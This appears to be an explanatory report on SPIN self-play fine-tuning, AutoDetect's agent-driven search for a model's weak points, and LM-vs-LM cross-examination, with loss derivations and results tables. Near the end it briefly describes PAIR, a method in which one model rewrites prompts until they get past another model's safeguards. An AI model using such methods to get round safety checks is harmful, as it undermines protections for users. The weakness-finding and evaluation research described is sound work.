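# Two language models in opposing roles: how SPIN, AutoDetect and cross-examination find weaknesses

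## What do SPIN, AutoDetect and cross-examination have in common?

SPIN, AutoDetect and cross-examination are three methods from 2023 and 2024 that use one language model, or one copy of a model, to expose another's errors. The usual ways of finding these errors have limits. A benchmark, a fixed list of questions with known answers, ranks models, but its questions are not adapted to a particular model's weaknesses. Asking a model to check its own answer takes less work, but the model often repeats its mistake.

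A language model is a program that continues a text, called the prompt. It computes a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, picks one, appends it and repeats until the response is complete. The probability of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore the product of its tokens' probabilities, $p_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_j p_\theta(y_j\mid x,y_{<j})$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Picking a token usually involves chance, so the same prompt can produce different responses, each called a sampled answer. Fine-tuning adjusts $\theta$ further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), each example pairs a prompt with a good answer, and training raises the probability of that answer.

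### Why benchmarks and self-checking fall short

In *AutoDetect*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2024) argue against relying on benchmarks. The people who write a benchmark want to compare many models, so they write the questions without looking at any one model's answers. Benchmarks also become less reliable over time, because their questions leak into training data and they are seldom updated. They report that GPT-3.5, Mistral Large and Claude 3 Sonnet scored above 90 percent on benchmarks such as GSM8K, a set of school word problems, but still made mistakes in simple geometry, such as finding an angle. A smaller model, Mistral-7B, was asked for a function that imports everything from a Python module and imported only the module itself. A benchmark of geometry questions would presumably have caught the first weakness, but someone would have had to suspect the weakness before writing the benchmark.

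The evidence on self-checking is newer and more mixed. In *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, Shen and Yao (2026) asked two Qwen models for a direct answer and then had them reason through the same question in full. When the direct answer was wrong, the full reasoning ended on the same wrong answer in 26 to 62 percent of cases, depending on the model and the benchmark. Shen and Yao also asked one of the models, Qwen3-8B, to choose between its midway and final answers when the two differed. It chose the final answer more than 95 percent of the time. When the midway answer was correct, the model chose it in none of the cases on one benchmark and in about 7 percent on the other.

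A common remedy is to sample many answers and take a vote, a technique called self-consistency. Whether the vote helps depends on how the errors spread. Let $p$ be the chance that a sample is right, and $\kappa$ the share of the wrong samples that land on the most popular wrong answer. The right answer then leads by

$$\Delta = p-\kappa(1-p),$$

and extra votes strengthen whichever answer is ahead. Take a model that is right 30 percent of the time on some question. If its favourite wrong answer attracts a fifth of its errors, the margin is 0.30 − 0.14 = 0.16 and voting helps. If the favourite attracts four fifths, the margin is 0.30 − 0.56 = −0.26, and a thousand samples only make the wrong answer look more certain. Sampling more from the same model changes neither $p$ nor $\kappa$. In votes over twenty samples that came out wrong, Shen and Yao often found every wrong sample on one and the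 same answer.

Models that write out long working before they answer, usually called reasoning models, often recheck their answers unprompted. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, examined the working of eight such models on five sets of mathematics problems. After a candidate answer had appeared, over 90 percent of the later re-examinations confirmed the preceding answer, and mostly under 2 percent turned a wrong answer into a right one. Some of the confirmed answers were right, so the 90 percent figure is not a failure rate. The re-examination took between 17 and 48 percent of the tokens and added between 1.4 and 3.5 points of accuracy.

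Models can sometimes correct their own answers without outside feedback. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026), five recent models revised their answers this way, and the pooled results showed gains on every benchmark. The largest gains came on satisfiability puzzles, where the task is to find true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. Such values are hard to find but easy to check by substitution, and revision removed about 66 percent of the errors on average. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the reported outcomes imply that 81 to 90 percent of initially wrong answers, depending on the model, were still wrong after critique and revision. Apparently, a model can correct its own work when checking an answer is much easier than finding one, but revision helps little when the check requires the same knowledge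 that the first answer lacked.

Two further experiments bear on why a second player might help even if it is the same model. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted identical errors in two places, either in the user's message or in the model's own half-finished reply, and compared how often the model still reached the right answer. His measure of the gap is

$$1-\frac{\text{accuracy after the model's ``own'' error}}{\text{accuracy after the user's error}}.$$

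The gap averaged 64.5 percent across 14 models without extended reasoning, but in reasoning models it was small or even slightly reversed. Planted errors also exaggerate the gap. When Tsui took mistakes that models had made naturally and left uncorrected, and presented them as coming from outside, the models caught only 4 to 11 percent.

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, ran a similar test with a false intermediate step, such as 5 × 16 = 96. They either left the step in the model's own reasoning or repeated it word for word as a user message, a tool output or a stored memory, then asked the model to audit the work. In ten of twelve combinations of model and subject, at least one of these relabellings significantly raised the rate at which the model explicitly rejected the false step, by 23 to 93 percentage points, though the samples were small, with 30 cases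 per combination. Final answers did not improve, since the models had often worked round the false step without mentioning it. Giving the claim to a second role therefore makes the model more likely to state an objection but does not add to its knowledge.

### The roles and the shared loop

The names for the roles vary from paper to paper, so this report uses the following terms. A *generator* produces the answers under test. A *critic* judges a given answer or points out its errors. An *examiner* chooses questions that might reveal errors, and the model it questions is the *examinee* or *target model*. The *judge*, which can be a model, a program, a reference answer or a person, determines the verdict on an answer.

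Researchers use a language model as a judge by giving it a prompt that contains the question, the answer and often a reference answer, and asking for a score. In AutoDetect the judge was GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's strongest models. It scored answers out of ten, and a score of three or less counted as an error. Human annotators checked a sample of 150 cases and agreed with GPT-4's labels in 88.7 percent of them.

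*Grounding* is information from outside the two players that settles whether an answer is right. It can come from running a program to see if it works, or from comparing an answer with one that a knowledgeable person wrote. A judge may lack grounding. If a model scores answers using only its own knowledge, its score is one more opinion, and it will pass any mistakes it shares with the generator.

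With these terms, one loop describes all three methods.

1. One player puts forward an answer or a question.
2. The other player responds to it.
3. Something decides whether there is an error.
4. The result serves as a verdict, a report or training data.

*LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) introduced cross-examination, which starts from a single factual claim. In the paper's example, the examinee has claimed that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. The examiner asks who the god of marriage is, gets the answer Hymenaeus, asks a few more questions and concludes that the original claim is incorrect. The method outputs only this verdict. The researchers used the known answers in their test data only to grade the method afterwards, so the loop itself has no grounding.

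AutoDetect starts with a target model and a description of a task, such as mathematics or Python coding. Software agents built on GPT-4 write questions, the target answers them, and the judge compares each answer with a reference answer that GPT-4 also wrote. AutoDetect then outputs the questions the target failed. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned some targets on the questions and reference answers from this search.

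SPIN (self-play fine-tuning) comes from Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*. The current version of a model answers prompts that already have reference answers, and training then produces a new version that favours the reference answers over the old version's answers. The method always treats the reference answer as the better one without comparing their quality, so an old answer as good as the reference would still count as the loser.

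| Method | Takes in | Puts out | Does it train a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-examination | One claim from the examinee | A verdict: correct or incorrect | No |
| AutoDetect | A task description and a target model | The questions the target failed | Optionally, the target |
| SPIN | A fine-tuned model, and prompts with reference answers | A new version of the model | Yes, in every round |

### Where the three ideas came from

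Each method is based on an idea from elsewhere. SPIN follows self-play in board games, where a program improves by playing against copies of itself and so always meets an opponent near its own level. Chen and colleagues trace the idea through Arthur Samuel's early work, published in 1959, the backgammon program TD-Gammon and AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by self-play. They also compare SPIN to generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces imitations and another learns to tell them from the real thing. AutoDetect is based on school assessment, in which a teacher sets questions across a syllabus and uses a student's answers to find weak points. Cross-examination comes from the courtroom. Cohen and colleagues quote the lawyer's question "Were you lying then or are you lying now?", which works because two contradictory statements cannot both be true.

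The way of settling who is right carries over least well from Go, teaching and the courtroom to language models. Go has rules that decide who has won, but conversation doesn't, so SPIN uses reference answers instead. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of answers limits how good the model can become. They describe these answers as human data, although the ones in their experiments came from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues generated with OpenAI's models. A teacher is supposed to know more than the student, and AutoDetect relies on a similar assumption. Cheng and colleagues expect weaknesses to be much harder to find once the target is as capable as the agents that question it. In court, a contradiction shows that something is false, but a consistent story may be false too. In most of the cases where cross-examination failed, Cohen and colleagues found that the examinee had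 also given wrong information in its replies, perhaps because it had a consistent set of false facts.

The loop is a comparison across three independent papers, none of which describes its method this way, and some of its terms fit one method better than another. "Adversarial" fits SPIN best, at least in its stated objectives. The older version is meant to produce answers that pass for reference answers, and the newer one is meant to tell them apart. However, the older version stays frozen while the newer one trains, and the newer one then replaces it. AutoDetect's agents search for low scores, but the target only answers the prompts it gets and has no opposing goal. In cross-examination, the prompt determined how hostile the examiner was. GPT-3 was instructed to prove the claim wrong, while ChatGPT was given the milder task of checking whether it was correct.

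The phrase "test each other" is also imprecise. SPIN's two players are the same model at successive stages of training. Cross-examination used one model under two different prompts in two of its three experimental settings; in the third, ChatGPT questioned a smaller model, LLaMA-7B. Only AutoDetect normally uses two separate models, and there GPT-4's agents question the target but the target doesn't question them.

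## How does SPIN train a model against its own earlier answers?

SPIN starts with a supervised fine-tuned model and reuses the prompts and reference answers from that fine-tuning. In each round, the current model answers every prompt. SPIN then trains a copy of the model to raise the probability of the reference answers relative to the current model's answers.

In one example from Chen and colleagues, the prompt is a question about how most commuters in Southampton travel. The reference answer includes a disclaimer about lacking current data and names buses as historically the most popular choice. The fine-tuned model wrote that 55 percent of commuters drive, 23 percent use public transport, 12 percent cycle and 10 percent walk, figures it had probably made up. After a round of training, the model also disclaimed having current data, gave no percentages and named public transport. The reference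 answer was preferred because it came from the dataset, not because anyone had checked how people in Southampton get to work.

### From a game to a single loss

Chen and colleagues derive the training rule from a game between a critic and a generator. Write $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for its reference answer, $p_t$ for the old model and $y'$ for the old model's answer, and let $p_{\text{data}}$ be the distribution from which the reference answers come. The critic is a function $f(x,y)$ that scores an answer, with a high score meaning that the answer looks like one from the dataset. An obvious aim for the critic is to make the average gap $f(x,y)-f(x,y')$ as large as possible. Nothing limits that gap, though, and training could push the scores of the old answers towards minus infinity. Chen and colleagues therefore minimise

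$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(f(x,y)-f(x,y')\big)\big],\qquad \ell(t)=\log(1+e^{-t}).$$

This is the logistic loss. It falls as the gap widens, but by less and less once the gap is large.

The generator's aim is to produce answers that score highly with the critic without moving far from the old model:

$$\max_p\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[f(x,y)]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_t).$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when they are the same. The number $\lambda$ sets the price of moving away. This problem has an exact solution,

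$$p(y\mid x)\propto p_t(y\mid x)\,e^{f(x,y)/\lambda},$$

so each answer keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its score.

So far the game needs two networks, one to score and one to write. SPIN gets by with one by reading the solution backwards. If the new model is $p_\theta$, the critic to which it is the ideal response must be

$$f(x,y)=\lambda\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_t(y\mid x)},$$

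apart from a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels when two scores are subtracted. SPIN searches only among critics of this form. Each of them is a language model compared with its predecessor, so finding the best critic also produces the next generator. Putting the log-ratio into the critic's objective gives the SPIN loss:

$$L_{\text{SPIN}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\ell\left(\lambda\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_t(y\mid x)}-\lambda\log\frac{p_\theta(y'\mid x)}{p_t(y'\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

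Suppose $\lambda=0.1$ and, partway through a round, the log-ratio is $+2$ for the reference answer and $-3$ for the old answer. The reference answer is then about seven times as probable as it was at the start of the round, and the old answer about a twentieth as probable. The margin is $0.1\times(2+3)=0.5$ and the loss is $\log(1+e^{-0.5})\approx0.474$, down from $\log 2\approx0.693$ at the start, when both log-ratios were zero. The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so values of $-1$ and $-6$ would give the same loss, even though the reference answer would then be less probable than before.

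### Where the process stops

For the logistic loss, Chen and colleagues prove what a perfectly trained round would produce:

$$p_{t+1}(y\mid x)\propto p_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{p_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}.$$

In an example with only two possible answers to a prompt, the old model gives them probabilities (0.8, 0.2), the dataset has (0.4, 0.6), and $\lambda=2$. The exponent is then one half, so the first answer gets $0.8\times\sqrt{0.5}\approx0.566$ and the second $0.2\times\sqrt{3}\approx0.346$. Rescaled to add up to one, these become (0.62, 0.38). Another round gives (0.51, 0.49), and further rounds move the probabilities towards (0.4, 0.6).

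SPIN's main theorem is that if the model already reproduces $p_{\text{data}}$, no other parameters achieve a lower loss, whatever the value of $\lambda$. If the model does not yet reproduce $p_{\text{data}}$, a lower loss exists for some $\lambda$, so training can still make progress. The proof of the first half uses symmetry. When both answers come from the same distribution, a pair is equally likely to appear in either order, so a critic that favours one answer lowers the loss in one order and raises it in the other. Because the loss function is convex, the increase is at least as large as the decrease. The second half holds because the loss starts to fall from $\log 2$ as $\lambda$ rises from zero, at a rate proportional to the divergence between model and data, so a small enough positive $\lambda$ is sufficient.

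The theorem assumes realisability, meaning that some setting of the parameters reproduces the data distribution exactly. It also concerns averages over entire distributions, whereas a real dataset usually has one reference answer per prompt. Finally, it identifies a point at which further training would leave the model unchanged, but doesn't prove that successive rounds reach it. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that ideal rounds converge to this point when $\lambda\ge1$, with each round shrinking the divergence between data and model to at most $1-1/\lambda$ times its previous size.

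The condition on $\lambda$ matters because, under the update formula, each round multiplies the model's error in the log-odds between any two answers by $1-1/\lambda$. With $\lambda=2$ the error halves, and with $\lambda=1$ it vanishes in one round. With $\lambda=0.1$ the multiplier is $-9$, so the ideal update would overshoot the target and end up nine times as far away on the other side. Chen and colleagues used 0.1 in their first three rounds and 5 in the last. Their runs did not diverge, presumably because two passes over the data at a very low learning rate stop well short of the ideal update. The theory therefore explains little about why the scores rose in practice.

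The best SPIN can do is match the reference answers, which is also where the loss of ordinary SFT is lowest. With unlimited data and perfect training, the two methods would end in the same place, so any advantage of SPIN has to come from getting closer to it in practice. SPIN might do so because it also trains on examples of what the model currently gets wrong and lowers their probability, while SFT only raises the probability of good answers.

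### How SPIN differs from DPO and from GANs

SPIN's loss closely resembles that of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. DPO trains on triples of a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one, where a person or a strong model has made the choice. It assumes that every answer has a hidden reward $r$ and that the first of two answers wins with probability

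$$\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}},$$

then expresses the reward as a log-ratio between the model in training and a fixed reference model. If the reference answer is the winner, the old model's answer the loser and the old model the fixed reference, the result is SPIN with the logistic loss.

Chen and colleagues nevertheless call SPIN and DPO fundamentally different. SPIN comes from matching distributions, so it works with other convex, decreasing losses, and it repeats by design, whereas basic DPO runs once. SPIN also needs no preference data, which is probably the biggest difference in practice. However, this means SPIN assumes which answer is better, while DPO uses pairs that somebody has compared. Li and colleagues warn that pairs with a wrongly assumed winner can destabilise training.

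SPIN resembles a generative adversarial network (GAN) more in its adversarial setup than in its formula. A GAN has two separate networks that keep changing in response to each other. In SPIN, one language model fills both roles at different times. The network that learns to tell generated answers from reference answers in one round writes the generated answers for the next. SPIN is therefore more like a series of training runs, each with new negative examples, than a live contest. Chen and colleagues also compare it to curriculum learning, in which training examples get harder as the model improves, because SPIN's generated answers become harder to tell from the references in later rounds.

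### What happened when Chen and colleagues tried it

The SPIN experiments started from zephyr-7b-sft-full, which Hugging Face made by fine-tuning Mistral-7B on UltraChat200k, a selection of 200,000 UltraChat dialogues. They drew 50,000 prompts from these dialogues, using only the first exchange of each, and ran for four rounds. From the second round on, training used the previous round's answers as well as the new ones, 100,000 in all. The four rounds took about 36 hours on eight A100 processors, mostly for training rather than writing answers.

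The main measure was the model's average score on the six benchmarks of the Hugging Face Open LLM Leaderboard. This rose from 58.14 to 60.80 after the first round, then to 62.12, 62.97 and 63.16. The gains shrank from 2.66 points in the first round to 0.19 in the last, which is consistent with the model approaching a limit, though the last round also used a much larger $\lambda$ and a lower learning rate than the first. On MT-Bench, where a strong model grades open-ended answers out of ten, the score rose from 5.94 to 6.78 over the first three rounds.

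More than three quarters of the leaderboard gain came from two of the six benchmarks. The score on GSM8K, the school word problems, rose from 26.76 to 38.97, and the score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, rose from 43.73 to 54.90. The score on MMLU, a broad test of subject knowledge, fell from 60.92 to 59.99, and the score on Winogrande, a test of common sense, also fell slightly. The model perhaps got better at using or presenting what it already knew, but there is no sign that it learned more facts. That would be unsurprising, because it had already trained on the same dialogues.

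Answers to two sample prompts show the benefits and limits of imitation. Asked whether two addresses in a short text were the same place, the starting model wrongly said yes. After one round it still said yes and added an invented history of the building, and after two rounds it correctly said no. Another prompt asked how the economy of Horsham compared with that of nearby towns. The reference answer disclaimed current data and suggested checking official statistics. After three rounds the model opened with the same disclaimer, but then cited a 2019 PwC report forecasting growth of 2.3 percent a year for Horsham, which isn't in the reference. The model had learned to copy the disclaimer but not to avoid unsupported claims, and no step in the training loop checks whether such a report exists.

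As a control, Chen and colleagues gave the starting model another epoch (one pass through the data) of ordinary SFT on UltraChat200k. Its average score fell from 58.14 to 57.23, so seeing the reference answers again did not explain SPIN's gain. They also extended the first round of SPIN. Most of the improvement came in the first two epochs, and extra training on the old answers never matched the result of the second round. This supports SPIN's central idea that fresh answers from the newer model help.

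Chen and colleagues compared SPIN with a DPO model trained from the same starting point on about 62,000 preference pairs evaluated by GPT-4. The DPO model averaged 61.31 on the leaderboard. SPIN was half a point behind it after one round and 0.8 points ahead after two. The comparison does not hold computing time equal, and it relies on the leaderboard alone because the MT-Bench table has no row for the DPO model. DPO also improved the finished SPIN model, raising its average another 0.89 points, to 64.05, with gains of more than four points each on TruthfulQA and Winogrande.

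Chen and colleagues showed that SPIN needed nothing further from a stronger model once the dataset existed, but OpenAI models had produced the UltraChat answers in that dataset. Those models were well ahead of a 7-billion-parameter model at the time, so the experiment was partly distillation, the training of one model on the output of a stronger one. Both sides of the DPO comparison depended on OpenAI's models, SPIN for answers and DPO for judgements. The experiment didn't test whether SPIN does as well with answers that people wrote.

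### T-SPIN: adding the first model's answers

*Triplets Better Than Pairs* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) raises two objections to SPIN. The first is that training becomes unstable when SPIN succeeds. If the old model's answer is identical to the reference answer, the two log-ratios in the loss cancel and the loss is $\log 2$ for every possible model, so any model is optimal.

The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion is too strong. A constant loss has no gradient, so a pair of identical answers doesn't change the model. If two answers differ but come from the same distribution, the symmetry argument above applies, and any real change to the model increases the logistic loss on average. Problems probably start a little before the two distributions match, when the real differences between them are small and the model learns accidental differences from a limited number of training pairs.

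The second objection is that SPIN's loss depends on how much each answer's probability has changed from the old model, but the model generates answers according to the probability itself. Suppose the log-probability of a reference answer rises from −60 to −55 while that of the old answer falls from −30 to −31. The log-ratios are $+5$ and $-1$, which clearly favor the reference answer under SPIN's loss, but the model is still $e^{24}$ times as likely to write the old answer.

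Wang and colleagues looked for this mismatch in SPIN's second round and found that nearly half of the samples had a higher reward but a lower log-probability. That figure alone is weak evidence, because even a model that matched the reference distribution perfectly would give the reference answer the lower probability in half of all pairs. They also found that the reference answers had a lower average log-probability than the model's own answers during the second and third rounds. This is stronger evidence, because a perfect match would have made the averages equal.

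Their repair, T-SPIN, adds a third answer $y_0$, which the initial model writes once at the start. The loss becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(\alpha\log p_\theta(y\mid x)-\alpha\log p_\theta(y'\mid x)\big)+\beta\,\ell\big(\alpha\log p_\theta(y'\mid x)-\alpha\log p_\theta(y_0\mid x)\big)\big].$$

The first part of the formula still favours the reference answer over the latest model's answer. The second favours the latest answer over the initial one, which provides a training signal even when the reference and latest answers differ little. The old model no longer appears in the formula because Wang and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards spreading probability over many answers. The critic's score is therefore $\alpha\log p_\theta$, the quantity that governs generation.

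However, SPIN's stopping theorem depends on having the old model in the formula. Without it, once a model matches the data, the first part of T-SPIN's loss is lowest for a model that gives all possible answers equal probability, so the data distribution is no longer a natural stopping point.

Wang and colleagues tested T-SPIN on the same Zephyr model, using 50,000 UltraChat examples and five rounds of training, and averaged the scores on ten benchmarks. In their run of SPIN, the average rose from 38.56 to a peak of 41.14 in the third round, then slipped to 40.62. T-SPIN was slightly behind SPIN after the first round but improved in every later round and finished at 43.47. Almost nine tenths of its gain came from GSM8K and IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum length. The third answer seems to matter, since the final average was 41.79 without the second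 part of the loss. Putting the old model back into the formula also lowered the average in every round.

### SPIF: limiting the reward

Li and colleagues started from a different weakness, which is that SPIN's implicit reward could grow without limit. They treated SPIN as a form of adversarial imitation learning, a framework common in robotics for copying an expert whose goals are unknown. One player learns a reward that separates the expert's behaviour from the learner's, and the other changes the learner's behaviour to earn more of that reward. In SPIN, the dataset serves as the expert and the log-ratio serves as the reward. Versions of the framework differ mainly in how they restrict the first player, and SPIN has no explicit restriction.

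Their variant, SPIF (self-play imitation fine-tuning), adds a penalty on the square of the reward, which corresponds to measuring the distance between model and data with a form of the $\chi^2$ divergence. The ideal reward for an answer is then

$$\frac{1}{c}\cdot\frac{p_{\text{data}}-p_t}{p_{\text{data}}+p_t},$$

which always lies between $-1/c$ and $1/c$. In the two-answer example above, the ideal scores under SPIN are $\log 0.5\approx-0.69$ and $\log 3\approx1.10$. With $c=2$, the value Li and colleagues used, they shrink to about $-0.17$ and $0.25$. The difference is greatest for a reference answer that the old model would almost never write. Its SPIN score grows without bound as the old probability approaches zero, while its SPIF score approaches 0.5.

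In training, this replaces the logistic loss with a squared error. SPIF moves the scaled log-ratio of a reference answer towards $1/c$ and that of an old answer towards $-1/c$, and a further term keeps each round's change small. The logistic loss keeps falling as the margin between the two scores widens, so even a pair with a misleading label keeps pushing them apart. The squared error is lowest when each score is at its target, so it stops pushing a score that has reached its target and pushes back one that has gone past it.

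The training curves fit this account. The size of the gradient started near 10,000 under SPIN and fell to around 0.0001, whereas under SPIF it mostly stayed between 10 and 100. Li and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the game is from equilibrium after $K$ rounds. The bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$ and grows with the square of the largest possible reward. It applies to an average over all the rounds and to a linear version of the game, so it doesn't directly cover the model they evaluated, which was the last one from a three-round run.

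### Does SPIN beat ordinary fine-tuning?

Both later papers reran SPIN alongside SFT, and their results are less favourable to SPIN than the 2024 results. The table gives average scores after the final round. The figures in the SPIF rows are averages of the scores that Li and colleagues report separately for four benchmarks. Each paper used a different set of benchmarks, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

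| Experiment and starting model | Start | SFT | SPIN | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN (2024), Zephyr-7B | 58.14 | 57.23 | 63.16 | – |
| T-SPIN (2026), Zephyr-7B | 38.56 | 42.01 | 40.62 | 43.47 |
| T-SPIN (2026), Mistral-7B | 42.51 | 44.17 | 42.32 | 45.02 |
| SPIF (2026), Qwen3-4B | 63.24 | 64.88 | 64.78 | 66.67 |
| SPIF (2026), Mistral-7B | 63.16 | 64.30 | 64.47 | 65.53 |
| SPIF (2026), Qwen3-14B | 72.91 | 73.29 | 73.35 | 74.02 |

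SFT had an advantage in the T-SPIN rows because it used all 200,000 examples, while the other two methods used 50,000. When SFT also used 50,000, it brought Zephyr to 40.65, almost the same as SPIN's final 40.62. In the SPIF experiments, where the data were equal, SPIN and SFT scored within 0.2 points of each other on all three models. Li and colleagues tested GSM8K separately, and there SPIN beat SFT by 0.6 points on Qwen3-4B and 2.2 on Mistral-7B.

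The sharpest disagreement is over what further SFT does to Zephyr. Chen and colleagues saw its GSM8K score drop slightly, from 26.76 to 25.85, while Wang and colleagues saw it climb from 25.85 to 42.25. Both groups used the same benchmark, so the difference more likely comes from how they ran the fine-tuning. If the later figure of 42.25 is closer to what well-tuned SFT can do, much of SPIN's apparent advantage in 2024 came from comparing it with a weak SFT baseline.

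The later comparisons also call for caution, because both groups were promoting their own methods and used SPIN as the baseline to beat. Li and colleagues did, however, use the official code and its recommended settings. Chen and colleagues designed SPIN for a model that has already trained on the reference answers, as the 2024 Zephyr model had. The T-SPIN experiments started from a pretrained Mistral-7B that had not yet been trained this way, so it had more to gain from SFT.

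Neither repair removes the limit on how much the model can improve. Li and colleagues continued SPIF on Qwen3-4B for six rounds, and the average score stopped improving after the third. SPIN does avoid the collapse that can occur when a model writes its own questions, because its prompts come from a fixed dataset.

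## How does AutoDetect search for a model's weak points?

SPIN trains a model on existing prompts, whereas AutoDetect has GPT-4 write new questions to suit the target model. Cheng and colleagues use different prompts to make GPT-4 act as several agents, including an Examiner that keeps a syllabus, a Questioner that writes the questions, and an Assessor that looks for gaps in the syllabus.

### The search, step by step

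1. The Examiner divides the task into categories and each category into at most six *knowledge points*, narrow skills that a few questions can test. People make small corrections to this list.
2. For each knowledge point, the Questioner writes five seed questions.
3. The target answers them, and GPT-4 scores each answer against its own reference answer, under an instruction to give a wrong answer no more than three out of ten.
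4. The program ranks past questions by score and shows the Questioner five of them, so that the target's weakest answers guide the search. The Questioner writes one new question that should score below three, the target answers it, and the result joins the history. This step runs ten times.
5. The Assessor reads the average scores and some of the failures. It either stops or proposes a new knowledge point, which the Examiner accepts if it is an important part of the task and differs enough from the existing points. An accepted point goes through steps 2 to 5 in turn.

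In step 4, the Questioner sees each earlier question, a short summary of what it tests, and its score, but not the target's answer. Its prompt also includes instructions to write questions that a language model could solve and that contain all the necessary information. Without these instructions, the easiest way to get a low score would be to write an impossible question.

A made-up run on word constraints shows how the search finds a weakness. Each of the five seed questions asks for a short text without certain words. The target scores 9, 9, 8 and 7 on the questions that ban one or two words, and 3 on a question that bans four. In the first search step, the Questioner therefore bans more words by asking for an explanation of biodiversity that avoids five, including "species", "habitat" and "variety". AutoDetect really produced this question, and Llama2-13b-Chat broke the constraint at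 the start of its answer by calling biodiversity "the variety of" something. In the made-up run, the judge gives this answer a 2.

In the second step, the biodiversity question replaces one of the easy ones in the Questioner's prompt. The prompt now includes two low-scoring questions with long lists of banned words, so the Questioner bans five words again but changes the subject to a holiday resort. The target manages this one and scores 7. After eight more steps, the Assessor reviews the failures and finds that most of them involve words from the usual definition of the subject. It proposes "defining a term without its usual vocabulary" as a new knowledge point, and the search starts again on that point with five new seeds.

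The Assessor adds test topics based on the target model's failures, so the topics differ between models. Under scenario simulation, for example, it added business and financial scenarios for Llama2-7b-Chat and poetic and satirical ones for GPT-3.5-turbo.

### What the success rate measures

The main result of a search is its identification success rate (ISR):

$$\text{ISR}=\frac{\text{number of answers that score below 4}}{\text{number of answers evaluated}}.$$

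ISR differs from a benchmark error rate because AutoDetect doesn't give every model the same questions. For each knowledge point, ten of the fifteen questions come from a search for the target's failures. If the target in the example failed one seed question and six search questions, its ISR would be 7/15, or 47 percent, although it failed only 20 percent of the seeds. More search steps or a better Questioner would probably raise its ISR without any change in the target.

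The published numbers allow a rough estimate of how much the search adds. For Llama2-7b-Chat, Cheng and colleagues give an overall ISR and an ISR for the search steps alone. If both come from the same run, and every knowledge point had five seeds and ten search steps, subtraction gives the failure rate on the seeds. They also tested the model on questions from Self-Instruct, a common method in which a language model writes new questions by imitating a few examples, without seeing the target's answers.

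| Task (percent of answers that failed) | Self-Instruct | AutoDetect seeds (estimate) | AutoDetect search steps | AutoDetect overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 20.4 | 16 | 56.8 | 43.3 |
| Mathematics | 71.5 | 74 | 96.1 | 88.8 |
| Coding | 38.7 | 40 | 92.4 | 74.8 |

On this estimate, the seed questions were about as hard for the model as ordinary generated questions, and the search then more than tripled the failure rate for instruction following and more than doubled it for coding. In mathematics, the search had little room to raise the failure rate.

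Averaged over the three tasks, ISR ranged from 69.0 percent for Llama2-7b-Chat to 21.5 percent for Llama3-70b-Instruct, with GPT-3.5-turbo at 36.1 percent and Claude 3 Sonnet at 31.0 percent. All ten models had their highest ISR in mathematics, although the questions were meant to be only high-school level. Mistral Large gave 82.82 degrees as the largest angle of a triangle with sides 7, 24 and 25, when the answer is 90 degrees. GPT-3.5 gave 21 as the tenth term of the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, when the answer is 55.

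ISR had a rank correlation of 0.95 with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers, even though each model faced its own questions. The ten models ranged from weak to fairly strong, so ranking them was easier than ranking closely matched models would be. Three runs on Llama2-7b-Chat gave ISRs within five points of each other on each task, but the questions differed between runs.

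### Targeting or distillation?

To test whether the failures were useful, Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned six open models on about 1,000 questions and reference answers from the search. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, because training all the parameters on so little data made the models worse. Llama2-7b-Chat's score on IFEval rose from 32.3 to 42.5 percent, with a prompt counted as correct only if the model followed every instruction in it. Llama2-70b-Chat gained 13.1 points on GSM8K. Llama3-70b-Instruct gained less, with increases of 2.2 points on IFEval and 0.2 on GSM8K, where it started at 92.2.

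These gains don't show that targeting a model's weaknesses helps, because a weaker model might have improved just as much by imitating GPT-4's answers to any 1,000 questions. The comparison with other sources of questions is meant to rule this out. OPRO and PAIR, like AutoDetect, search for low scores. OPRO repeatedly shows a language model its past attempts with their scores and asks for a better one. In PAIR, which comes from safety research, one model keeps rewriting a prompt until it gets past another model's safeguards. The table shows the results for Llama2-7b-Chat. The coding benchmark is HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems.

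| Source of the training questions | ISR, instruction following | IFEval | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 32.3 | 18.9 | 13.4 |
| Self-Instruct | 20.4 | 35.7 | 21.5 | 14.6 |
| OPRO | 72.9 | 34.8 | 21.3 | 14.0 |
| PAIR | 62.3 | 37.2 | 24.6 | 15.2 |
| AutoDetect (search steps only for ISR) | 56.8 | 42.5 | 25.9 | 18.7 |

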